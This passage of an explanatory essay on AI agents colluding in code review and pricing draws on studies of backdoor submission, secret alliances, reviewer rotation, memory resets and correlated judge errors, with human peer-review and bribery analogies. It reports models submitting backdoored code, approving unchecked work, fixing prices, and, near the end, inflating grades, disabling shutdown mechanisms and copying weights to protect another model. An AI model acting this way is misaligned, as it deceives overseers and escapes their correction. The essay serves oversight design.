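A study of code review suggests that models do use the freedom to choose. In *Studying Coordination and Collusion in Multi-Agent LLM Code Reviews*, presented at a NeurIPS workshop in 2025, Za, Panos and colleagues gave seven frontier models an incentive to get code with a backdoor (a hidden way into the program) past review. Over ten rounds, six of the models submitted impaired code in 34.9% to 75.9% of attempts. GPT-5 largely refused, submitting it in at most 10% of attempts.

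Saboteur models from the GPT, Gemini and Claude families also sent 29.2% to 38.5% of their review requests to other saboteurs, compared with the 20% expected from random choice. Za and colleagues treat this as a sign of possible selective coordination. If the company assigned reviewers at random, it would remove about a third to a half of these pairings. One request in five would still reach a saboteur, so random matching would help much more in a pool with fewer saboteurs.

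Agents may also choose their partners badly. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz offered models in four-player games a secret advantage, either a private channel or a strategic hint, which they openly described as unfair. A model that accepted had to pick a partner, and the alliance took effect only if the partner agreed. Ten of the twelve models accepted both offers at least 98% of the time.

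When offered the hint, GPT-4.1 chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner 97% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 95% of the time. Claude refused every invitation, so only 3% and 5% of their offers, respectively, led to an alliance. When they were offered the private channel, these rates rose to 30% and 23% because they picked Claude less often. Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly always chose GPT-4.1 for the hint, and almost all of its alliances took effect.

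Random matching would have helped GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 collude. The other partners they invited seem to have accepted, so a random draw among the three other players would have produced an alliance about two-thirds of the time. Random matching hinders colluders only if they can tell who is willing to collude. The code-review models apparently could, at least to some extent, but GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 could not.

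The experiment also shows how much players gain when the player who can challenge them colludes with them. Zeng and Rudzicz had small open models use the private channel in one of the games, a bluffing card game in which only the next player may challenge a claim. After pairs began using the channel, they challenged 30.7% of claims, down from 97.6%, and their average score per game rose from about 10 to 32. Nearly three-quarters of their private messages contained a promise not to challenge each other.

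### Random assignment in human peer review

Scientific conferences have the same problem with people. Reviewers often bid for the papers they want to read, and a program then assigns papers to maximise the total match with reviewers' expertise. A reviewer who has made a deal with an author can bid for that author's paper. *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments* (Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) cites a computing conference where investigators found a group of authors and reviewers doing this.

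A completely random assignment would send many papers to people who don't understand them. Jecmen and colleagues instead let the organisers cap the probability of each pairing. Their method has two steps:

1. A program finds the probability for each reviewer and paper that gives the best expected match without exceeding any cap or anyone's workload.
2. A lottery draws one complete assignment that respects those probabilities and workloads.

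Suppose three reviewers score 10, 8 and 3 for how well they match a code change. Without a cap on each reviewer's chance of being assigned, the first always gets it. With a cap of 50%, the first two each get it half the time, for an average score of 9, so the company gives up 10% of the match quality. Choosing among all three with equal probability would average 7 and give up 30%.

The loss was similar with real data. For a machine-learning conference with 2,435 reviewers and 911 papers, capping the chance of each reviewer-paper pairing at 50% kept 90.8% of the best possible match quality. In a simulation, the reviewer ranked eighth by expertise for a paper never received it without bidding, but could guarantee getting it under the usual system by bidding for it and against every other paper. With the cap, no reviewer could raise the chance of getting a paper above 50%.

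Even with a 50% cap, a pair of colluders that tries twice has a 75% chance of succeeding at least once. Lower caps protect better but reduce match quality more. The organisers can also keep reviewers from the same institution off the same paper. When Jecmen and colleagues divided the reviewers into groups of 15 and never let two from one group review the same paper, match quality did not fall. The code-review company could treat copies of one model as such a group.

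Match quality may matter less for AI agents than for scientists. If all the reviewers are copies of one model with the same tools, they are equally suited to review a given change, so the company can pick among them with equal probability without getting a worse match. But copies are also the most likely to share a willingness to collude.

Jecmen and colleagues leave open how to handle reviewers who collude after random assignment gives them each other's papers. One approach from crowdsourcing is to make each reviewer's reward depend on another reviewer drawn at random. Liu and Chen (2017), in *Sequential Peer Prediction*, use a rule by Dasgupta and Ghosh for tasks where nobody can check the answers. A worker earns a point for agreeing with a randomly chosen colleague on a shared task, minus the agreement expected by chance given how both answered their other tasks.

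Suppose half of all changes are sound, and honest reviewers judge changes correctly 90% of the time. Two honest reviewers then agree 82% of the time. Chance accounts for 50%, so each earns the difference, an average of 0.32 points. Reviewers that approve everything always agree, but chance accounts for all of that agreement, so they earn nothing, even if they arranged it in advance.

The rule still rewards some kinds of agreement. Colluders that based their verdicts on an irrelevant feature found in half of all changes would always agree and earn 0.5 points, more than the honest reviewers. Copies of one model could also earn extra points for sharing a blind spot, since the rule treats agreement on a mistake the same as agreement on the truth.

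## What happens when overseers are rotated or colluders replaced?

A company that picks a new reviewer for every change loses the benefit of a reviewer that knows the project. Rotation is a compromise in which one reviewer stays with the project for a term, such as a week, and then another takes over. The aim is to separate the reviewer from the agent it reviews before they come to rely on each other for favours.

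Replacing the reviewer weekly may be too slow to prevent collusion. With the payoffs used earlier for fixed partners, colluders stay loyal if there is at least an even chance that they will work together again. Suppose the company replaces the reviewer with probability *r* after each change. The chance of another change together is 1 − *r*, so loyalty stops being worthwhile only when *r* is above one half. The reviewer then handles fewer than two changes on average. A reviewer that is replaced weekly and handles forty changes a week works with the same writer again after thirty-nine of them.

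In theory, rotation should deter collusion more when both agents know the handover date. A favour done on the last change before the handover won't be returned, so neither agent has a reason to do one. The same reasoning then applies to each earlier change, back to the first. But the language models in *CoopEval* didn't weigh future rounds this carefully, so an operator shouldn't rely on this effect.

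### Evidence from bribery experiments

Governments rotate officials for the same reason. U4, an anti-corruption resource centre, describes customs administrations that move officers between offices at regular intervals, and in 1998 the German federal government issued a directive to rotate staff in sensitive posts. It is hard to tell from such cases whether rotation works, because corruption is difficult to measure and governments usually act after a scandal, when people are more careful anyway.

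Abbink (1999), in *Staff Rotation*, tested staff rotation in a laboratory study, published in a journal in 2004 as *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy*. In each of 30 rounds, a participant playing a firm could offer a bribe of up to 9 talers, the experiment's currency, to a participant playing an official. Making an offer cost 2 talers. If the official accepted, the bribe tripled in value, and there was a 0.3% chance that both players would lose everything they had earned. The official then chose between an honest decision, which paid both players 36 talers, and a manipulated one, which paid the firm 56 and the official 30 and cost each of the 16 other participants 3.

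If the firm pays a bribe of 6 talers and the official manipulates the decision, each player ends up with 48. But an official who takes the bribe and then decides honestly gets 54, so the firm has to trust the official to give up 6 talers. Doing so makes sense for the official if more bribes are likely to follow.

Abbink compared 18 pairs from an earlier experiment, who stayed together for all 30 rounds, with 27 firms and 27 officials who changed partners at random every round. With changing partners, the average bribe fell from 2.93 talers to 1.65, and the share of manipulated decisions fell from 43.3% to 14.3%. Manipulation fell proportionally more than bribes because officials were also less likely to return the favor after accepting a bribe.

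Later experiments found similar effects on officials but mixed effects on firms. Bühren (2020), in *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, found that when partners were strangers, officials in both countries reciprocated bribes less often, and German firms offered fewer and smaller bribes. Fisar, Krčál and colleagues (2020), in *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle*, studied officials who had committed themselves to reciprocating bribes. Rotation didn't change the share of firms that offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer of them and made fewer harmful decisions.

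These results probably overstate what weekly rotation would achieve. The experiment randomly matched participants with a new partner every round, which Abbink calls an idealised version of staff rotation. It also left out the drawbacks of rotation, such as retraining and the time an official needs to settle into a new post. Rules that make companies change their auditors involve the same trade-off, since the outgoing auditor takes its knowledge of the client with it.

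Rotation may also work less well with AI agents. Abbink expected it to work partly because a firm can't predict how an unfamiliar official will behave. But if every reviewer is a copy of one model, the writer can predict the new reviewer about as well as the old one.

### Many small risks or one large one

If some overseers are corrupt from the start, rotation changes the pattern of risk but doesn't lower the average. Suppose 10 of the company's 100 overseers would collude, and a panel of three votes on each important change. Two corrupt members are enough to pass a bad change. Of the 161,700 possible panels, 4,050 have exactly two corrupt members and 120 have three, so a panel drawn at random has a corrupt majority with probability 4,170/161,700, or about 2.6%.

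| Over 50 important changes | Same panel throughout | New panel each time |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of changes judged by a corrupt majority | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Chance of at least one | 2.6% | 73% |
| Chance of more than five | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| Chance of all 50 | 2.6% | Practically zero |

Fresh panels are the better choice when the company can recover from a few bad changes but not a long run of them. For example, it can refund customers after one billing error, but a panel that passed every such error for a year might ruin the company. Honest panels will also work on the same code and may notice what a corrupt one let through.

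A fixed panel is better when a single bad change would be a disaster, such as a leak of every customer's records. The company then needs to minimize the chance of ever having a corrupt majority, and it can vet three overseers more thoroughly than 100.

The 73% figure assumes that a colluding writer gets to try all 50 times. If honest panels always catch a bad change and the company removes the writer the first time it is caught, the writer has only one attempt, and its chance of success is 2.6% under either arrangement. Fresh panels are therefore much safer when a caught writer is removed than when it can keep trying, provided the writer can't see who is on the panel and wait for a corrupt one.

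### Does collusion end when the reward does?

An operator that has found a colluding pair can change the agents' rewards, replace one of the agents or erase their memory. Cahyono tested all three in the game described earlier. The rule in that game requires agents to reject each other's work because the full log won't fit in their messages, but accepting the work earns a higher reward.

Pairs played with the reward until both agents had accepted each other's work in two episodes, which Cahyono counted as formed collusion. Cahyono then saved each pair's complete history and resumed it many times, changing one thing each time, so that each pair could serve as its own comparison. Cahyono used 15 histories for each of three models, GPT-6-Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. The 45 histories and the control groups produced 1,325 runs, most of which lasted five episodes after the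 change.

The table gives the share of those episodes in which both agents accepted without the log.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, the reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops without notice | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, with a notice | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Penalty of 10 points, unexplained | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Penalty of 10 points, with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
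| Reward stops and both agents lose their memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |

So the reward started the collusion, but the agents didn't need it to keep colluding. The notice lowered GPT-6-Luna's collusion in only 8 of its 15 histories, which could be chance. One DeepSeek agent reasoned, "Note the reward is no longer paid, but still follow protocol. Accept." By then it apparently thought the protocol required it to accept.

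The penalty should have stopped any agent that was maximising its reward. A correct acceptance earns 10 points and the penalty takes 10 away, so accepting without the log earns at most zero, while rejecting earns at least zero. But the agents saw the penalty only as a lower total over four episodes and may not have connected it with their acceptances. When an audit message named the violation, GPT-6-Luna colluded less in all 15 histories, but DeepSeek did so in only 6 and Gemini in 3. An operator that penalises agents should tell them why, though even then the penalty may have little effect on some models.

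The agents kept accepting after the reward stopped, and a tendency to repeat past behavior doesn't explain why. To test that explanation, Cahyono cut off the histories before the first joint acceptance, when the record was mostly rejections, and changed the rule to allow verdicts based on a summary. In 88 of 90 cases, the agent's first verdict was to accept, whereas an agent repeating its past behavior would mostly have rejected.

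The two situations also differ in incentives, because the new rule gave agents a reason to accept, while ending the reward removed the reason to accept without giving them much reason to reject. Still, pairs that had never received a reward rejected every time, so past rewards clearly affected agents' choices.

### Replacing one of the colluders

To replace a colluder, Cahyono erased one agent's memory, which in effect put a newcomer in its place under the same name. With the reward stopped, the newcomer never accepted unverified work, and no pair colluded again. But the remaining colluder still accepted unverified work in 73% of its verdicts with GPT-6-Luna, 99% with DeepSeek and 56% with Gemini. Telling GPT-6-Luna's colluder that its partner was new made no difference, and none of the 146 reasons it gave for its verdicts mentioned the replacement.

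The study counts an episode as collusion only if both agents accept, so by that measure the collusion was over. But if the code-review company replaces the writer, it still has a reviewer that approves code without checking it, and one such approval is enough to let a security hole through.

With the reward still in place, collusion came back. Within five episodes, it had formed again in 15 of 30 GPT-6-Luna runs, 13 of 15 Gemini runs and all 15 DeepSeek runs. When both agents were new, it formed in 2, 4 and 15 of 15 runs, respectively. Newcomers learned to accept from the reward, like fresh agents, and a colluding partner clearly made them accept more often only in Gemini. Collusion seems to have returned faster mainly because only one agent had to change its behaviour. If a fresh agent has a 50% chance of accepting by a certain episode, the chance that both agents accept by then is 25% for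 two independent fresh agents, but 50% for a newcomer paired with a committed colluder.

Rotation can therefore increase the number of colluding pairs if the agents keep their memory. Suppose the company splits up one colluding Gemini pair and matches each agent with a newcomer. At the rates above, an average of about 1.7 of the two new pairs would collude within five episodes. If the company had kept the old pair together and paired the newcomers with each other, the average would be about 1.3. For GPT-6-Luna, splitting the pair would help slightly, with 1.0 colluding pairs instead of 1.1. These numbers assume that the old pair would have kept colluding, and the samples are small.

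Choosing a newcomer from another model didn't prevent collusion from forming again. Across six combinations of models, it did so in 69 of 90 runs, compared with 38 of 90 when both agents were new. The newcomer's model affected how quickly collusion returned. A DeepSeek newcomer joined a Gemini colluder in all 15 runs, while a GPT-6-Luna newcomer did so in 7. Cahyono tested these cross-model replacements only while the reward continued.

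A newcomer trained to wait for evidence is more promising, but it may not correct the agent it works with. The agents that Luo and colleagues trained rarely accepted without the log, even when paired with an untrained partner. The untrained partner still accepted in 69.0% of its verdicts, almost as often as when paired with another untrained agent. These pairs had no history of collusion, so it isn't known how the trained agent would fare with an established colluder.

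### Why simpler pricing programs lose their collusion

A new partner is much more disruptive for pricing programs like those of Calvano and colleagues, which use a method called Q-learning. In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022) trained pairs of such programs separately and then matched programs from different pairs. On a scale from 0 (competitive profit) to 1 (monopoly profit), average profits with training partners were between 0.70 and 0.87, depending on the firms' costs. With new partners, profits fell to about the competitive level, even though those partners had also learned to collude in an identical market.

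Each program had fitted its strategy to one rival. Two pairs might settle on the same high price but respond differently to a price cut, so the responses that kept one pair's price high didn't work with a program from another pair. When Eschenbaum and colleagues let the programs continue learning, a fairly high level of collusion returned, but slowly. The original training had taken more than two million rounds on average, which few real markets would allow.

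Collusion did survive a change of partner in some markets when the programs had only their own last price to go on. This limited them to simple strategies, which transferred better. That may explain the contrast with language models. Cahyono's agents had learned simply to treat a summary as good enough evidence, regardless of who sent it.

The two studies also involve different games, and there is little evidence on what happens when an operator replaces a language model that sets prices. Cahyono tested this in a pilot on three markets where GPT-6-Luna firms were colluding. After one firm was replaced, both prices were in the collusive range in only 9 of 30 periods, compared with all 30 when neither was. But the new firms opened above the monopoly price, so the replacement broke up the collusion by making customers pay more.

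### Full and partial memory resets

Erasing both agents' memory when the reward stopped ended collusion in all 45 histories. A complete reset also destroys useful experience, so an operator might prefer to delete only the part that carries the collusion. Cahyono tried this with three parts of the record, again with the reward stopped:

| Deleted from both agents' memory | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
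|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Messages they had exchanged | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| Private reflections | 66% | 100% | 90% |
| Reasons given with verdicts | 26% | 99% | 100% |

Only one of the nine partial resets ended collusion completely, and an operator could not have known in advance which one would. The result for reflections is surprising because Luo and colleagues trace the start of collusion to reflections that loosen the rule. Agents may need such a reflection to begin accepting but not to continue, since by then the record also contains their past verdicts and the reasons for them.

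Whether collusion survived also depended on how it began. After Gemini agents lost their messages, pairs that had drifted into collusion continued in 22% of episodes, while pairs that had made an explicit agreement continued in 96%. Cahyono suggests that the agents had restated the agreement elsewhere in their records. Only five Gemini histories began with an agreement, so the result needs replication.

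An operator could also let agents remember only recent work. In a small test with five GPT-6-Luna histories, collusion stopped at once when the agents kept only their last two episodes. When they kept the last five, it faded as the rewarded episodes dropped out of memory. With full memory, it stayed at 72% for ten episodes. Luo and colleagues object that restricting history removes what makes agents useful on long jobs, and two episodes is a very short memory.

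Even a complete reset stops collusion only temporarily if the reward for colluding remains, because the agents still have a reason to learn it again. All 15 DeepSeek pairs with wiped memories were colluding again within five episodes. A company using that model would have to reset the agents every few tasks, which would leave them with almost no memory.

A reset also has to cover everything that persists between sessions. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (Das, Tay and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent with a harmful goal could pass it on to a later agent without one. Removing the agents' memory tools cut the share of runs in which this happened from 71% to 11%, but didn't end it because other storage remained available. When another model screened each memory entry instead, the share was 34%.

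Das and colleagues created the harmful goals through prompts and did not study collusion. They say their results show that such transfers can happen, not how often they occur naturally. But the lesson probably applies to colluders too. If the company clears a reviewer's memory but leaves its old notes in the project folder, the reviewer may read them again.

### How far the results apply

Cahyono found this persistence in one game, played mostly on code-analysis tasks. When GPT-6-Luna agents searched databases, they still colluded in 12 of 25 episodes after the reward stopped silently, but in only 1 of 25 when they received a notice. On the code tasks, collusion was still at 56% after the notice. The comparison rests on only five database histories, but it suggests that a plain announcement may work much better on some tasks than others.

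The experiment may also overstate how persistent collusion is, because it included only pairs that had begun colluding within ten rewarded episodes. Pairs that took longer might have stopped more easily. The agents also kept a full transcript, whereas many deployed agents work from summaries or look up selected memories. Cahyono notes that collusion may behave differently in such systems.

The collusion was also fairly mild. In another test with GPT-6-Luna, an auditor asked each agent whether it had received its partner's full log, and the partner lost 10 points if the agent said no. Colluders had accepted work without the log in 50 of 60 verdicts, but none lied to protect its partner. They also rejected most work whose author had warned them it might be wrong. An operator could learn a lot from such agents by asking them. Agents that deliberately planted security holes together might not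 answer so honestly.

### What rotation needs beside it

The most effective intervention was to remove the cause of the collusion. Once complete logs could be sent, the established colluders in Cahyono's experiment accepted planted faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases. Nobody had to detect, penalize, replace or reset them.

This looks better than Luo and colleagues' results, in which untrained agents kept accepting without the full log even when they could have sent it. One likely reason is that Cahyono scripted the delivery of the faulty work, according to the published settings, so the evidence did not depend on the agents choosing to send it. The test also included only faulty work, so it can't show whether the colluders would have approved sound work once they had the log.

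This suggests that the code-review company should first find out why reviewers are rewarded for approving code without evidence, and deliver the test logs to them automatically. It should then reset the agents that have colluded, including the one it plans to keep. After that, rotation can prevent new partnerships from forming. If the company rotates agents first, each colluder will take its habits to a new project, where the same reward will train its next partner to do the same.

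The company also has to decide what to hand over to a new reviewer. The previous reviewer's notes would save it from relearning the project, but with language-model agents the notes may also pass on the collusion, whereas a human official who changes posts leaves the old relationship behind. The company could instead prepare the handover from the code, the test logs and its own rules, and leave out past messages, verdicts and the reasons for them. Neither Cahyono nor Das and colleagues tested how well a reviewer would do its job with only those materials.

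## Does giving different roles to different models help?

If a company rotates copies of one model through a reviewing job, each new reviewer thinks much like the last. The company could give the job to another developer's model instead. Different models can still collude, and Cahyono's colluders often drew in newcomers from other models. But different models should find it harder to coordinate by relying on similar reasoning, and they may share fewer mistakes.

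### Why copies act alike

A language model gives every possible next word a probability and then draws one. Copies of a model have the same weights, so the same input gives them the same probabilities. Suppose two copies each have to pick one of ten equally good solutions, and the model picks one 70% of the time and another 30%. The copies will choose the same solution 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time without exchanging a message. Two agents picking at random would match 10% of the time. A writer and a reviewer have different instructions, so their choices will match less often than those of copies with the same input.

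Two competing shops can end up with high prices this way even if neither shop's model takes the other shop into account. Suppose both shops ask the same model for a weekly price, and it recommends a high price in half of all weeks, depending only on the industry news. Both shops then charge the high price in the same weeks, so a customer who always buys from the cheaper shop pays it half the time. If the shops used unrelated models that independently recommended the high price half the time, both shops would charge it in only a quarter of all weeks.

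In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) tested how well more than 20 models coordinate without communicating. They reused questions from experiments with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham, such as which of five times of the week to choose. In one version, players scored only if they chose the same option as a partner they couldn't contact. In another, they had no partner and just picked an option.

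Even with no partner to match, Llama models gave matching answers to the Nottingham questions 2.21 times as often as expected by chance, and Qwen models 1.99 times, compared with 1.20 times for people. Models from one family also coordinated substantially better than a mixed group, because their answers varied less.

Different models can still coordinate if one option stands out to all of them. When researchers advised models to choose the option most unlike the others, the models almost always chose Ontario from a list whose other entries were American states. So an operator can't assume that models from different developers will choose different solutions, especially if the task has an obvious one.

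Aharon and colleagues tested whether more reasoning helped two models coordinate. It didn't, and sometimes made coordination worse. When the larger model reasoned longer, it often chose the first option on the list, which fails if its partner sees the options in another order. An operator might therefore make silent coordination harder by shuffling the options separately for each agent. This is untested as a measure against collusion, and matching harmed nobody in these games. The results show that models can coordinate silently, but not that they would use this ability against their principal.

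### What correlated errors do to a panel

Copies that think alike also tend to make the same mistakes, which makes a panel of them less useful than it looks. Suppose *n* reviewers score each change and the company averages their scores. Let σ² be the variance of one reviewer's error, a measure of how widely it scatters. If the errors are independent, the variance of the average is σ²/*n*. If the errors of every pair have correlation *r*, it is σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. The panel is therefore as reliable as this many independent reviewers:

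*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Five reviewers with a correlation of 0.6 are equivalent to 5/(1 + 4 × 0.6) = 5/3.4, or about 1.5 independent ones. Adding more reviewers hardly helps, because the result can never exceed 1/*r*, about 1.7 here.

| Correlation between errors | Five reviewers are worth | A hundred reviewers are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.8 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

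The formula assumes that all the reviewers' errors have the same variance, that every pair of reviewers has the same correlation between their errors, and that the company weights the scores equally when averaging them. It leaves out any bias that all the reviewers share. If they all give insecure code two points too many, the average will be two points too high however many reviewers there are. The formula also describes only honest mistakes, so it doesn't cover a reviewer that notices a security flaw and deliberately approves the code.

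For yes-or-no verdicts, the chance that every reviewer misses a hole is more useful. If two reviewers each miss 10% of holes and their misses have a correlation of 0.6, both miss 0.1² + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 6.4%, compared with 1% if they were independent. For five reviewers, the pairwise correlation alone doesn't determine this chance. If they share a single verdict 60% of the time and judge independently otherwise, which also gives a correlation of 0.6, all five miss about 6% of holes, compared with one in 100,000 for five independent reviewers.

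### How similar are models from different developers?

Two accurate reviewers agree most of the time, so agreement alone is a poor measure of similarity. If each judges 90% of changes correctly, they will agree on 82% even when their mistakes are independent. Error consistency, a measure Geirhos and others developed for image classifiers, corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. The two reviewers above agree on 92.8% of flawed changes, so their error consistency is (0.928 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.6, the same as the correlation.

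In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) extended this measure to account for whether two models give the same wrong answer and how confident they are. They then had nine models judge other models' answers to thousands of hard questions without seeing the correct solutions. Every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own.

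The higher scores that judges gave to similar models were partly deserved, since the models most similar to a good judge also tend to be accurate. But similarity and score were still linked after the researchers controlled for accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, one Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct but only 67% of a larger Llama model's, even though the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version of the test, with 51% right against 41%.

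*LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations* suggests that a model judging an answer in effect answers the question itself and compares the results, which makes it more likely to approve the work of a copy. A reviewer can therefore favour code written by a copy of itself even if it cannot identify the writer and gets nothing in return.

Using another developer's model may help less as models improve. Goel and colleagues found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* describes a study of over 350 language models in which two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. With three possible wrong answers, random errors would match a third of the time. The overlap was greatest among the largest and most accurate models, and it persisted across providers and architectures. The 60% is a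 rate of agreement, not a correlation, so it can't be used in the formula above.

These studies are already dated. Goel and colleagues' judges, for example, came out in 2024, so a company can't infer from them how often two current models miss the same holes. It can measure this by planting known holes and recording which ones each model misses. Suppose the writer and a reviewer from the same family would each miss 10% of the holes, and their misses have a correlation of 0.6. As before, 6.4% of the holes would get past both. A reviewer from another developer would miss 15%, but its misses have a correlation of only 0.2 with the writer's. About 3.6% would then get past both, so the less accurate reviewer is the better choice.

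### Sellers that differ in patience, data or method

Fewer shared mistakes don't necessarily mean less collusion. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) tested several kinds of difference between sellers in a repeated pricing game, mostly using the open model DeepSeek-R1. Each agent saw its own price, sales and profit but had to work out how customers responded to prices. The researchers made an agent patient or impatient by telling it to maximise profit over a longer or shorter period, and varied its data access by giving or withholding the competitor's past prices.

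| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two impatient | about 0% |
| Two patient | 22% |
| One patient, one impatient | 10% |
| One with more data, one with less | 7% |
| One language model, one Q-learning program that has stopped learning | 2% |
| One language model, one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| One larger model, one smaller (32 and 14 billion parameters) | 21% |
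| Three patient | 36% |
| Four patient | 11% |
| Five patient | 3% |

The first results fit cartel theory, in which collusion needs patient members that can detect and punish undercutting. An impatient seller also gives its partner less reason to keep its own prices high.

The figures in the table don't establish Keppo and colleagues' conclusion that diversity in time horizons itself disrupts collusion. One patient and one impatient seller raised prices by 10%, about midway between the 0% of two impatient sellers and the 22% of two patient ones, so the lower average patience might explain the whole effect. Testing this would require a comparison with two moderately patient sellers. Similarly, separating the effect of unequal data from that of less data would require a comparison with two sellers that each lack the other's prices. An operator may not care which explanation is right, since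 making one agent less patient or less informed lowered prices.

The Q-learning programs, which learn by trial and error like those of Calvano and colleagues, didn't settle into lasting collusion with a language model within 1,000 rounds. Keppo and colleagues suggest that the programs couldn't interpret the prices the language model set to signal cooperation. Customers still paid 8% more than the competitive price when the programs kept learning.

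Using models of different sizes barely changed the final price, although the sellers took much longer to reach it. The larger model led by setting a high price, and the smaller one followed. Their different abilities seem to have given them roles that made collusion stable. Prices were also higher with three sellers than with two, but fell with larger groups.

The main patterns held in a check with a closed model, GPT-5-mini, and the agents also responded to an instruction not to collude. That is more encouraging than the experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, in which a written ban didn't reduce the same model's collusion. The two markets differed, so a company shouldn't count on either result in its own system.

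### How one different seller can break collusion

Keppo and colleagues' experiment does not establish how many sellers have to be different. Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan (2025), in *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems*, prove that in a large market, one can be enough. In their model, the seller with the lowest price makes the whole sale, prices range from 0 to 1, and costs are zero. One seller stops using its AI agent, and a person sets its prices by a "no-regret" strategy, which over time does about as well as the best single fixed price would have done.

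To see how the proof works, suppose ten AI agents share the market equally at a price of 1, so each earns 0.1 per round on average.

1. The agents' strategies form an equilibrium, which means that no seller can earn noticeably more by switching to another strategy. The seller that switches therefore earns at most about 0.1.
2. Had it always charged 0.5, it would have made the sale whenever all its rivals charged more than that. It has no regret, so this would have earned at most about 0.1 too. The rivals can therefore all have charged more than 0.5 in at most 20% of rounds.
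3. The same argument applies to every other price. Adding up these limits gives an average market price of at most 0.1 × (1 + ln 10) = 0.33.

Collina and colleagues prove that the limit for *N* sellers is (1 + ln *N*)/*N* if the seller that switches was earning no more than the median profit. The limit is about 0.06 for a hundred sellers but 0.85 for two, so one different seller guarantees little in a small market. If *M* sellers switch, the price is at most *M*/*e*^(*M*−1), whichever sellers they are. This limit is 0.41 when three sellers switch and 0.09 when five do.

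The proof also requires that the AI agents don't know that anyone has switched. If they know and can adapt their strategies, the price can stay high no matter how many sellers there are. Similarly, the earlier argument for mixing honest reviewers into a pool worked only if the colluders didn't know how many honest reviewers there were.

The guarantee also depends on the exact strategy. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) proves that two sellers can sustain very high prices even if both use no-regret strategies of this kind. A stricter rule prevents this by requiring that a seller couldn't have earned more by consistently replacing any price with another, such as charging 7 every time it charged 8. Requiring "a different algorithm" is therefore too vague for a company or regulator to rely on.

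### Four developers' models in one market

In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) tested more directly whether models from different developers collude less. Four sellers set prices over 200 rounds without communicating. They used Gemini, Claude, GPT and DeepSeek models in eleven combinations, ranging from four copies of one model to one of each. All the sellers had the same instructions and the same kinds of information.

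Mixing models made no significant difference overall. How much the sellers colluded depended mainly on which models took part. Four Claude sellers captured 79% of the extra profit a monopolist would make compared with competing firms, four Gemini sellers 72%, and four DeepSeek sellers 24%. Four GPT sellers captured none because their prices drifted so far above the monopoly price that they lost customers.

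Mixed markets that included Gemini were more collusive than the single-model markets they were based on, while those that included Claude were less collusive. Gemini opened with the highest prices, and its rivals charged slightly less. Once the market settled, Gemini responded to a new price cut only about one time in five, so its rivals could undercut it and keep most of the benefit. As a result, Gemini earned less than DeepSeek or Claude.

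This kind of collusion hardly depends on threats. It also complicates enforcement, because an investigator who looks for the firm that profited most would find a follower rather than the firm that raised prices.

Only the market with one model of each kind was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. GPT prevented prices from settling whenever it ran two of the four sellers, but unstable prices can still be high. Lee also notes that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found similar levels of collusion whether two firms used the same provider or different ones.

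Lee used each developer's cheapest model with reasoning set as low as possible, so the ranking may not hold for flagship models. But the experiment shows that a mix of models can collude more than one of those models alone. For example, a company that replaced two of its four DeepSeek sellers with Gemini would increase collusion even though its sellers were more diverse.

### Do models protect models from other families?

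A reviewer from another developer might also favour the writer just to keep it from being shut down. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz asked seven models to grade another model's work or manage the server that held the other model's weights. If a model did its task faithfully, the other model would be shut down.

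Nobody told the first model to prevent the other model's shutdown, but all seven models tested in that role sometimes tried. They inflated scores, disabled the shutdown mechanism or copied the weights to another server. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the mechanism in 99.7% of trials when it had a record of working well with the other model. Claude Haiku 4.5 openly objected and refused the task. All seven also protected models they had worked badly with, though less often.

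The model at risk didn't ask for help or offer anything, so the effect doesn't depend on a deal that a monitor could find. A reviewer that knows a rejection could end the writer's run may have a motive to approve bad code.

A replication posted on LessWrong, *Peer preservation in LLMs*, tested five of the models. It confirmed that they protected other models and did so more after a good working relationship, but the rates were less consistent. Gemini 3 Flash's results differed from the original ones by more than 20 percentage points. The original team also got different results when it ran that model again, perhaps because Google had changed it.

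The choice of model matters here too, because the tendency isn't universal. *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* describes a separate experiment with four models, in which some overrode the shutdown, some refused to take part, and some complied fully.

It is less clear whether the effect extends across model families. Neither Kahn's account nor the replication compares how a model treats its own family with how it treats others. In the replication, however, four models protected a human employee from dismissal about as much as they protected an AI agent from shutdown. If they protect people as much as they protect other AI systems, they are unlikely to protect only their own family. Choosing a reviewer from a different supplier therefore probably won't solve this problem. It would make more sense not to tell the reviewer about its history with the writer or what will happen to the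 writer after a rejection.

### Which differences matter?

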